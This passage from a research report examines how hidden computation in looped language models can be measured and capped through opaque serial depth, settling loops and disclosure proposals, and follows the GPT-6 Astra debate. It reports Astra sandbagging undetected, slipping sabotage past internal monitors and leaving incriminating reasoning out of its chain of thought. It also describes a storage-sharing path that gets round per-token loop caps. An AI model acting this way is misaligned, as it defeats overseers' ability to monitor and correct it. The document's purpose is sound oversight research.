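Hoque and colleagues suggest that protected hardware could run the model and sign a receipt for the computation, or that the provider could supply a cryptographic proof of it. They tested neither and note that overhead at scale and the need to trust hardware vendors remain problems. They also warn that hardware that only counts tokens would sign a valid receipt even if the reasoning was padded. For a looped model, the receipt should therefore come from the inference itself and identify the weights, the input, the output and the number of block executions.

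Even a perfect receipt shows only that the steps ran. A failed version of Huginn predicted text equally well with one loop or 32, so a receipt for all 32 loops could have been accurate even though 31 of them were useless.

### When the answer stops changing

A researcher can check whether later loops changed the answer by decoding a prediction after every loop and finding the loop after which it stops changing, or settles. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, did this for each answer token in eight models, using maths problems, arithmetic and a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. The next table shows the share of tokens that settled at the first loop, averaged over four sets of prompts.

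| Model | Loops run | Tokens settled at loop 1 | Average settling loop | Average loop at which the gate fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 6 | 80% | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| Ouro-Thinking 1.4B | 6 | 76% | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 6 | 89% | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 6 | 85% | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| LoopUS 1.7B | 20 | 33% | 2.1 | 18.7 |
| Parcae 1.3B | 8 | 88% | not given | no gate |
| Rec-OLMo | 16 | 88% | not given | no gate |
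| Huginn | 16 | 33% | not given | no gate |

Most tokens settled at the first loop in six of the eight models. In LoopUS, which converts an ordinary Qwen3 model into a looped one, 96% of tokens settled by the second loop. Only Huginn's tokens settled gradually, taking 8 to 11 loops for 90% of them to settle.

Ouro's gate seems to fire wastefully late partly because of how Olszowiec and colleagues define firing. They count the gate as having fired once its output rises above 0.5 and stays there, whereas Ouro adds up the exit probabilities and exits when the total reaches a threshold. If the gate gave 0.4 at every loop, it would never fire by their definition, but with a threshold of 0.5 Ouro would exit after two loops, when the total reaches 0.64 (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4). The researchers also ran Ouro for six loops, although its designers trained it with four, and the gate's average firing point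 falls in the two extra loops.

Ouro does far better on MMLU with four loops than with one, so the tokens that settle late must matter, even though a large share have already settled after one loop. Many tokens in any answer are easy to predict from the preceding words, but a single wrong digit can ruin a calculation.

Olszowiec and colleagues also had the models write their answers with all their loops, and only then decoded every loop's predictions over the finished text. A token that settles at the first loop may therefore follow from an earlier token that needed several loops.

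They also report that in Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73 to 88% of the change in the probabilities came after the top token had settled. This result is less informative than it seems, because the measurement starts with the change from loop 1 to loop 2. If the top token settles at loop 1, all the measured change therefore comes afterwards. A model in which 80% of tokens settle at the first loop will usually score about 80% or more, even if the later loops barely change the probabilities.

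### A run with four loops and a settling loop of one

Suppose a model runs four loops on a multiple-choice question, and its probabilities for the answers are as follows.

| Loop | A | B | Other answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The executed depth is four, but the settling loop is loop 1, because A is the most probable answer after every loop. If the software always chooses the most probable answer, loops 2 to 4 make no difference to this reply. If it samples from the probabilities instead, it returns A 45% of the time after one loop and 90% of the time after four.

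If A is correct, every loop also lowers the prediction error by more than 0.1. A gate that matched Ouro's training target would rise above 0.5 only after a loop that lowered the error by less than 0.005, so it would favour continuing through all four loops even though the answer never changed. A gate that lets the model keep looping after its answer settles may therefore be working as trained.

Settling loops take account only of the leading answer. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, use a measure that takes account of the whole probability distribution. They wanted to know how many layers of an ordinary transformer really influence its prediction, because many layers contribute little. Their measure uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to the hidden state of an earlier layer. The prediction after layer ℓ is

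q_ℓ = softmax(LayerNorm(h_ℓ)·W_U)

where h_ℓ is the hidden state, W_U is the output matrix and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If p is the final prediction and ℓ* is the layer where KL(p ‖ q_ℓ) is largest, the depth is

d_lens = the first ℓ after ℓ* for which KL(p ‖ q_ℓ) ≤ ε

Starting after the peak excludes an early layer whose prediction happens to resemble the final one before later layers move away from it. The threshold ε sets how close a layer's prediction must be to the final one to count as a match.

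The same formula works for loops if each loop counts as a layer. In the example, the divergence from the final probabilities after each of the four loops is 0.45, 0.23, 0.04 and 0. The lens depth is three with ε = 0.1 and two with ε = 0.3. One run can have an executed depth of four, a lens depth of three and a settling loop of one, so anyone reporting "depth" needs to specify which measure they used.

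Vegesna and Dahal call their measure an imperfect proxy. An intermediate layer may hold the right answer in a form that the output matrix can't decode, which makes the answer seem to arrive later than it did. This is less of a problem for Ouro, whose training scores the prediction after every loop. It could matter for Huginn, which was rarely trained with only one or two loops.

### Useful work behind a stable answer

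Later loops may check an answer without changing it. Suppose a model produces 56 for 7 × 8 in the first loop and checks it in the second. The answer stays the same, but the check could have corrected it if it had been 54. Knowing the loop at which the answer to one question settled therefore isn't enough to tell whether later loops checked it or did nothing.

A large set of questions can show whether later loops improve a model's predictions. Olszowiec and colleagues had the model predict each next token in the prompt, where they knew the right answer, and counted how often the later loops corrected or spoiled the first loop's prediction.

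| Model | Wrong at loop 1, right at the end | Right at loop 1, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 7.0% | 2.4% |
| Ouro-Thinking 1.4B | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Huginn | 19.1% | 2.5% |

The later loops clearly helped Huginn and the basic Ouro model, but made the Thinking models worse at this task. Those loops don't necessarily harm the Thinking models' answers, since reading a prompt is a different skill from solving the problem in it. The comparison also includes two loops beyond the depth Ouro was trained for. In the 1.4B model, accuracy peaked at 60.5% and fell to 58.0% by the sixth loop.

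A loop can also prepare information for later tokens without changing the current one. This would explain why Ouro did so badly on grade-school maths when its developers kept only the first loop's attention data. Olszowiec and colleagues found another sign that later loops do useful work, using passages that stated the answer to a question. In Ouro 1.4B, attention from the last prompt token to the answer's position was very low at the first loop. By the third loop, it had grown 16-fold, to about twice what it would be if the model spread its attention evenly.

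### Removing or swapping latent steps

Researchers can test more directly whether a step matters by removing a continuous thought, or by replacing it with noise or a thought from another question. If a thought from a problem with the answer 12 makes the model answer 12 to a different problem, the thought probably carries that result. If shuffling or removing thoughts has no effect, the model may not be using them on those questions.

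A removal test has to count both the answers that become wrong and the answers that become right when thoughts are removed. In the sweep by Li and colleagues, the model missed some problems with six thoughts that it solved with fewer, so a test that counted only new errors would overstate how useful the six thoughts were. The test also needs to limit the text after the thoughts, because the model can replace missing latent work with written work, as it may have done in the tree-planting example.

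Interference can also break something other than reasoning. Olszowiec and colleagues added noise to the state from which the loops start. Ouro and LoopUS receive the prompt only through that state, and noise four times as large as the state made them answer with broken or unrelated text. Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo receive the prompt again at every loop and normally start from noise. Noise 50 times as large as their starting state hardly changed how often their answers were broken, though it changed the wording.

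The damage to Ouro therefore shows where it stores the prompt, not how much reasoning its loops do. With the noise lowered to twice the size of the state, Ouro 1.4B still wrote fluently but sometimes misread the request. It refused 25% of safety prompts, down from 73%. But of the 73 cases in which it stopped refusing and stayed on topic, it followed the harmful request in only 12 and answered a harmless misreading in 24.

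A better test would interfere with one loop at a time and leave the input intact. It would also use replacements that resemble the model's normal states, because large noise can push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. If several steps carry the same information, removing any one of them may have no effect, even though removing them all would.

### Whether the steps did the reasoning

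A step can change the answer without doing any calculation the task requires. For example, it might correct the format or raise the probability of a memorised answer. To test for reasoning, researchers therefore need tasks whose intermediate results they can identify in advance.

*Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition* (Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee, 2026) trained a one-layer looped transformer to add numbers with their digits written in reverse, so that the model produces the ones digit first. The model used PonderNet's halting method and received no information about the positions of the digits. Models trained on short numbers got more than 99% of sums exactly right at up to 1.8 times the training length.

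Ibrahimli and colleagues then decoded the hidden state at the position before each answer digit after every loop. Digits further along the number took more loops to become readable. The hidden state changed most around the loop where the correct digit became readable, and the halting probability rose just afterwards. A version with 40 fixed loops and no halting learned sums of the lengths used in training but did much worse on longer ones, although they trained only one such model.

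These measurements suggest that the loops carry out an ordered calculation, but the researchers call the evidence observational. They didn't change the intermediate results to test whether the later digits depend on them.

The growing number of loops also doesn't show that addition requires more of them. Once the model has written a digit, it can work out the carry into the next column from the column it just finished. If that column contains 7 and 5 and the model wrote 3, the column must have received a carry of 1, since 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, and it must pass on another 1. Working out the carry therefore doesn't need to take longer for later digits. The model may need the extra loops to find the right pair of digits without position information.

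Other tasks with supposedly known numbers of steps have a similar problem. Suppose a prompt gives a table that links each of 100 codes to another code and asks where code 17 leads after eight links. Following the links one by one takes eight lookups. But a model could finish in three sequential rounds by working out in parallel where every code leads after two links, then combining those results to get four links, and then eight. The minimum number of sequential steps is therefore the number the fastest parallel method needs, and researchers can rarely prove that a given method is the fastest.

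Random tables prevent the model from remembering the answer, and with 100 possible endpoints a lucky guess is rare. Questions about real facts are a weaker test, because the model may skip the middle of a chain if it saw the start and end together in training. Decoding the intermediate results helps rule this out, but they aren't always present. Li and colleagues cite earlier research that found complete sequences of intermediate results for short chains but only partial sequences for longer ones.

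### Tests without a chain of thought

Another way to measure hidden reasoning is to make the model answer immediately and see how hard a problem it can solve. The tester turns off any thinking mode, asks for only the answer and rejects responses that show intermediate steps. Lei and colleagues found that models often ignore the instruction, so this last check is necessary.

These tests show how much models usually gain from intermediate steps. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a GPT-2 model trained to answer immediately solved 14% of GSM8K problems, while one trained to write out its working solved 49%. With six continuous thoughts, GPT-2 solved 40%, closing about three-quarters of the gap. The training methods differed, so the thoughts may not account for the whole gain.

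Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used this kind of test to estimate models' time horizons. It had models solve easy maths problems without a chain of thought and estimated how long each problem would take a person. It then used a method developed by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, to find the problem length, in human time, at which a model solves half the problems. A model that solved 75% of one-minute problems, 50% of three-minute problems and 25% of nine-minute problems would have a horizon of three minutes.

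The human times are the weakest part of the measurement. Redwood asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long the median participant in AIME, a mathematics competition, would take on each problem. Redwood considers the estimates roughly reasonable but says that times from real people would be better. If every estimate were twice the true time, the horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but comparisons between models would stay the same. Errors that grow with a problem's difficulty would also distort the comparisons.

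Human minutes also don't measure serial steps. A person may spend three minutes on multiplication that a model does partly in parallel or from memory. The horizon measures how hard a problem the model can solve without visible reasoning, which is the capability that matters for oversight, but not how many loops or layers contributed.

Success on a test gives a lower bound on how much a model can compute without writing out its steps, provided that the test excludes memorised answers, lucky guesses and hidden text. On a test with four options, a model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 40%. A model that solves new problems well above the guessing rate must be able to do the hidden calculation its method requires. A better prompt might show that it can do more.

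A wrong answer is much weaker evidence than a right one of how much a model can compute, because the model may lack a fact, misunderstand the format, deliberately hold back, or need a different prompt to solve the problem. Filler tokens roughly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations, so a tester who tried only the plain prompt would have underestimated what the model could do without reasoning in words.

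### What an outsider can check

A customer with no access to the weights can test the model without a chain of thought, using new problems whose answers are hard to guess. If the provider offers an effort setting, the customer can also send the same questions at each level, with the same limit on written tokens, and compare accuracy and delay. A consistent difference would show that the setting has an effect, but not whether the model ran more loops, generated hidden text or switched to a different set of weights.

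A customer who sees only a single final answer can't tell at which loop the answer settled, or remove a latent step to see what it did. Any report that the model used no reasoning tokens also comes from the provider. If the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can run these tests on a copy, but that doesn't prove that the provider's service runs the same model with the same number of loops. For a private model, the customer would need an independent auditor with access to the weights, or a signed receipt from hardware that the provider can't alter.

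## Capping hidden computation by architecture: opaque serial depth

An auditor has to check each run to find out how many loops a model ran. A developer could instead design the model so that it can do only a limited amount of hidden computation before it has to write something readable. The auditor would then need to check the design only once.

The idea comes from the argument that an ordinary transformer can do a long sequential calculation only by writing some of the steps down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives this as one reason to read models' reasoning for signs of bad intent. The paper was written by around 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, according to the news site TNW (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial tasks, at least until hidden states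 become as easy to interpret.

### The longest path between readable outputs

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, turned the argument into a number. They treat everything a model does while answering as one large circuit, in which each gate performs a simple operation on one or two numbers. Someone then marks the points in the circuit that people can read. In a model that reasons in text, these are the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between readable points:

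opaque serial depth = the largest value of Depth(f_u) over all readable points u

Here f_u is the function that computes u from earlier readable points, and Depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes f_u. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of weights. Without this limit, almost any function would count as shallow, because a very large table could list the answer to every input.

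Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps in a circuit they can write down, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. One example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a nonlinear function, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by weights in parallel, adds the products in pairs over two rounds, and applies the nonlinear function, which takes four steps. The output takes three more. The circuit's depth is therefore nine, although the network does 24 multiplications.

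The same method gives the following bounds for Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, where T is the number of tokens in the context.

| Model | Formula | Depth at the longest context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8·log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10·log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16·log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20·log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the context length adds only 8 to 20 steps.

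Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published software that computes a bound from a model's code in seconds. For Gemma 3, the bound is about 28% too high because the software misses some shortcuts. They used it on a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters and got a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that mixtures of experts probably have lower depth, but part of the gap exists because their model has 28 layers and Gemma has 48. The gap per layer is smaller, at about 146 steps compared with 235.

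### What each architecture allows

The definition lets us compare designs before training them. In the next table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the width of the hidden state.

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L·(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network that carries a hidden state from token to token | (L + T)·log D |
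| Transformer with K continuous thoughts | K·L·(log T + log D) |
| Model that keeps rewriting a memory of hidden states | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

A looped transformer fits the first row if L counts each layer as many times as it runs. The row for continuous thoughts assumes that people can't read them.

An ordinary transformer can write a million tokens of reasoning with barely any increase in opaque depth, because the count restarts at every token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want models to combine a long total computation with short hidden stretches in this way.

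They expect short hidden stretches to limit hidden planning because of a result in complexity theory. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that can be solved reasonably fast can't be solved by any shallow circuit of reasonable size. One of these is planning when actions have uncertain outcomes. But the theory describes how the necessary depth grows with problem size. It doesn't identify a plan that would need 12,000 steps, so it can't be used to set the cap.

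A cap also depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, and whether training pushed that text towards human language or something else. They admit that both checks involve judgement. Even a readable token is only a snapshot of the computation. A text diffusion model, which drafts many tokens at once and then revises them, could have low opaque depth even if its drafts explained very little.

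### Redwood's rules for readable text

In September 2026, Redwood Research proposed a version with stricter rules for what counts as readable. Tokens qualify only if they meet three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce them from material that people understand, which can include code and images.
- The developer has not added new symbols without a human meaning.
- The developer has not retrained the model to use the tokens as a code for some other kind of data, such as its own hidden states.

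Continuous thoughts fail these conditions. So do the 64 invented tokens of Abstract Chain-of-Thought, even though they are discrete and an operator can count them. Written reasoning passes even if reinforcement learning has garbled it, so a low depth under these rules doesn't guarantee a chain of thought that people can follow. Redwood accepts this because it wants companies to be able to calculate the depth before training, when nobody knows how legible the text will be.

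Redwood also counts steps differently. Its gates can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can do what takes several in the method used by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at DeepMind. For Gemma 3 1B at the same context length, Redwood gets a depth of 1,954, while the DeepMind method gives 4,490. A company could more than halve its reported depth by switching methods, so Redwood recommends reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both counted the same way.

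For a standard transformer, Redwood gives the estimate

depth ≈ layers · (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from adding numbers in pairs. The estimate assumes that every layer attends to the whole context, that each attention head is about 128 values wide, and that the feedforward part is four times as wide as the hidden state.

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a context of 32,768 tokens, which gives 26 · (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. The estimate is within about 1% of Redwood's detailed count, though partly by luck, because 22 of the layers attend to only 512 tokens.

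### A 60-layer model with and without loops

Take a larger model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. The logarithms are exactly 13 and 17, so the depth is

60 · (4·13 + 17 + 17) = 60 · 86 = 5,160

Looping all the layers multiplies opaque serial depth by the number of loops. For latent reasoning, Redwood calculates opaque serial depth by multiplying the depth of one forward pass by the number of latent steps.

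| Version of the 60-layer model | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| No loops | 5,160 |
| All layers run 2 times | 10,320 |
| All layers run 3 times | 15,480 |
| All layers run 4 times | 20,640 |
| All layers run 16 times | 82,560 |
| Six continuous thoughts | 30,960 |
| 128 abstract tokens | 660,480 |

Redwood reports that no open model with a written chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. A cap of 17,000 would limit this model to three loops. If only 20 of its 60 layers looped, the model would execute 100 layers with three loops, for a depth of 8,600.

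The figure of 17,000 describes existing models, and no experiment has shown that monitoring works below it and fails above it. It is mainly useful for identifying designs that depart from what developers have experience with. Redwood estimates that on current trends, ordinary scaling increases depth by a factor of about 1.22 a year, so doubling takes three to four years, whereas running every layer twice doubles depth immediately.

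Other proposed caps use other units. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an analysis on an online forum, quotes a proposal by the researcher Fabien Roger to count a model as relying mainly on text if it performs no more than 100,000 serial operations between words. By his count, one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so the cap would allow 250 loops. Redwood's formula gives about 8,000, so the same cap would allow only 12.

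Depth can also rise for harmless reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly normalises groups of 16 numbers, which adds about 12,200 steps even though it uses no learned weights and very little arithmetic. Redwood calls this a flaw in its measure and would let companies argue for exceptions, so applying the measure would still require some judgement. Depth can also understate hidden work, because a swarm of models that exchange hidden states could do vastly more of it than one deep model without being much deeper. Redwood suggests tracking the total arithmetic between readable outputs as well as depth.

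### What OpenAI has said about Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the closest example of a real test of such a cap. On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the technique was recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied the next day that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

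Kahn also writes that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This seems to confirm that Astra loops, although Pachocki's quoted statement doesn't mention loops. A week later, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still called the claims about the architecture rumours. Pachocki has promised more details.

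OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card calls the decrease substantial, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra repeats some of its layers | Press reports; Pachocki's statement neither confirms nor denies it |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's word; OpenAI has not published either depth |
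| Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests |
| Repeated layers caused the decrease | Unresolved; Pachocki blames the general trend on other causes |

Pachocki compared Astra's depth with that of GPT-4, from 2023, but the loss of monitorability is relative to Sol. Redwood Research thinks OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. For example, if GPT-4 had a depth of 10,000, Sol 7,000 and Astra 20,000, Pachocki's statement would be true, but Astra would be almost three times as deep as Sol.

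If both of OpenAI's statements are accurate, keeping depth within twice GPT-4's wasn't enough to preserve monitorability. The limit may have been too loose, or the drop in monitorability may have had little to do with depth. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. A model could learn both from training without extra layers.

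Other findings fit the depth argument better. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. But OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could hide reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This would be expected if the model can work out only short plans in the computation between tokens. Redwood considers greater depth a plausible contributor but says the cause is unclear.

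### Loops compared with ordinary layers

Several commentators responded to the news by arguing that repeating layers makes a model no more opaque than adding layers does. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times. Each token passes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the model is as deep as an ordinary eight-layer one. If a harmful plan took 1,000 layers of processing, a model that runs 200 layers per token could not complete it between two tokens, whether or not some of those layers are repeats.

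Raschka adds that reusing layers doesn't suppress written reasoning. A model that does more work per token may write less, but he expects the same from any larger model, such as Sol compared with its smaller sibling Luna. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that a 32-layer model run twice would be slightly easier to monitor than a 64-layer one, because it has fewer distinct computations available.

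This argument is convincing for two models of fixed and equal depth. It also means that a cap on loops alone would not limit depth, since a developer could build the same depth from ordinary layers.

The main objection is that the depth could be raised later. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, points out that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" that OpenAI currently keeps low. A developer normally trains a new model to double the depth of an ordinary one, but the 60-layer model in the example could go from two loops to 16, raising its depth from 10,320 to 82,560, without any change to its weights.

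Whether running more loops is worthwhile depends on how the developer trained the model. Huginn's maths performance improved up to about 16 loops, but Ouro's got worse beyond four. Greenblatt therefore asks whether Astra would perform better with more loops, perhaps after a little fine-tuning, and whether its architecture makes it easy to increase depth in the next model. An ordinary transformer's depth isn't entirely fixed either, since RecurTrace turned a finished Qwen3 model into a looped one by training a small add-on.

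Other companies could also go further than OpenAI. Kahn reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, made this point in his reply to Pachocki and called for an industry standard with precise technical specifications. The largest published looped models offer some reassurance because they run only two to four loops. But all are much smaller than Astra, and the best number of loops could be different at its scale.

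### How low the cap would have to be

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, who co-wrote the 2025 position paper with Pachocki and others, doubts that a cap near current depths restricts much. The circuit complexity experts he asked had so far told him that a depth limit is useful only if it is very low. He calls a depth in the hundreds a "fake bound". *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* takes him to mean hundreds of layers, since existing models already perform thousands of serial operations.

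Merrill and Sabharwal's calculation for paths through networks shows why he might be right. Going from 32 layers to 80 raises the limit from networks of 128 points to networks of 2.1 billion, so a cap that allowed two and a half times the depth would barely limit a model on that problem. However, their result shows what a model could do in principle with the right weights, and training may not find those weights.

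Evidence from real models on how much extra layers help is mixed. The same forum analysis cites an experiment in which models with 1.3 times as many layers could solve, without writing out steps, problems that take humans twice as long. At that rate, doubling the layers would increase that time about sixfold. The researchers weren't very confident in the number because the models differed in other ways too. The analysis also cites a rough estimate by Joey Yudelson that doubling a model's ability to evade monitors would take six to eight times as many layers. Both figures are for ordinary layers, and repeated ones probably add less.

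A cap of twice GPT-4's depth is too generous if the first estimate applies to the skills that matter for oversight, but it leaves a fair margin if the second does. The analysis includes a guess that a model might need 10 or 20 times GPT-4's depth to work out, between tokens, a robust way to fake the records of its actions.

### A hidden path from one token to the next

A limit on loops per token caps hidden computation only if late loops can't pass their results back to early ones. Normally they can't, because when a model runs its third loop on a token, attention reads what the third loop stored for earlier tokens. Information can move to later tokens and later loops, but not back to earlier loops.

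Separate storage for every loop takes a lot of memory, so Geiping and colleagues also described a way for Huginn's loops to share storage. Suppose a model runs ten loops but has storage for only five. Loop 6 then overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 7 overwrites what loop 2 stored, and so on. When the next token enters its first loop, attention reads a result from the previous token's sixth loop. The model can build on that result for another five loops and pass the new result to the following token in the same way.

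After 1,000 tokens, the longest hidden path could be about 5,000 loops, although no token went through more than ten. The tokens in between could be meaningless filler. Geiping and colleagues themselves noted that sharing makes the computation deeper than the number of loops suggests. (LoopCoder-v2 also passes hidden states from one token to the next, but always to a later loop, so its paths still end at the last one.)

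Opaque serial depth would include the whole path, so the problem is with caps that count loops per token. Pachocki didn't say whether his figure covered one token or a whole answer. No public evidence shows that Astra shares storage in this way, and if it did, its depth over a long answer would almost certainly be more than twice GPT-4's. The model would also have to learn to use the path during training.

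### Astra's results without a chain of thought

An informal test from September 2026 looked for signs of unusually long hidden calculations. It gave OpenAI models lists of simple instructions, each of which updated one of a few variables, and asked for a final value without any written reasoning. Astra could handle lists about four times as long as Sol could and seven times as long as GPT-4 could before its success rate fell to 50%.

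The tester then noticed that Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long list from statistical patterns without doing all the steps. New versions of the test used operations that made such shortcuts harder, such as only swapping values. All the models scored lower on these versions, and Astra's lead over the others shrank to a factor of about three.

Astra could have a sevenfold advantage with at most twice the depth, because a model doesn't have to follow such a list one instruction at a time. If it combines neighbouring instructions in parallel, as it could with the table of linked codes, a list seven times as long takes only about three more rounds. Astra's training may also help it make better use of the same number of layers. The test therefore shows that Astra can do more without writing, but not that it is deeper. It included no models from other companies, and the count of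 zero reasoning tokens came from OpenAI.

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar jump on maths problems. It estimated that without a chain of thought, Astra could solve half of the problems that take a person about 30 minutes, well above the trend for earlier OpenAI models. The institute warned that Astra's training data may have included some of the problems, which would inflate the estimate.

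An increase in what a model can do without writing out its reasoning is a concern for oversight, whatever the cause. A cap on depth can't prevent an increase that comes from better use of the same layers, so developers would also need to measure these abilities.

### What developers would have to disclose

An outsider can't check any of this from a single statement about present depth. Four disclosures would settle most of the dispute over Astra.

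| Disclosure | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| The largest number of loops used in training | How far could someone raise the setting with the existing weights? |
| The average and maximum number of loops in deployment | How deep are the runs that customers and employees use? |
| Performance with more loops, with and without brief fine-tuning | Would anyone gain by raising the setting? |
| Which hidden states pass from one token, or one model, to another | Does a limit per token also limit the whole answer? |

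Performance at higher settings is the most important of these for Greenblatt's objection. If Astra had been trained with at most three loops and got worse with eight, the low setting would be close to a real limit. If it had been trained with up to 32 and kept improving, the present depth would be a choice that OpenAI could quickly reverse. The model would also need to be tested after a little more training, because STARS made Ouro much better at eight loops that way.

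Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to publish the approximate distribution of opaque serial depth across their most capable models, including the largest depth in real use, and to have a third party verify it. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model from six months earlier. That includes internal prototypes, since a company can drop a design more easily before it has built a product on it.

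Redwood thinks the verifier could rely on interviews with employees and a way for them to report false statements, without seeing the architecture. This protects trade secrets but is much weaker than replaying a run or checking a signed receipt. It would work better for facts that many employees know, such as the number of loops in training, than for a software setting that a few engineers could change between reports.

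Redwood also wants companies to report how well their models perform without a chain of thought relative to their overall ability. A new architecture that improved performance without a chain of thought much faster than overall ability would stand out even if its depth looked modest. Companies would share this evidence regularly, for example every six months, and publish in advance what results they would require before using an architecture that allows much more hidden reasoning.
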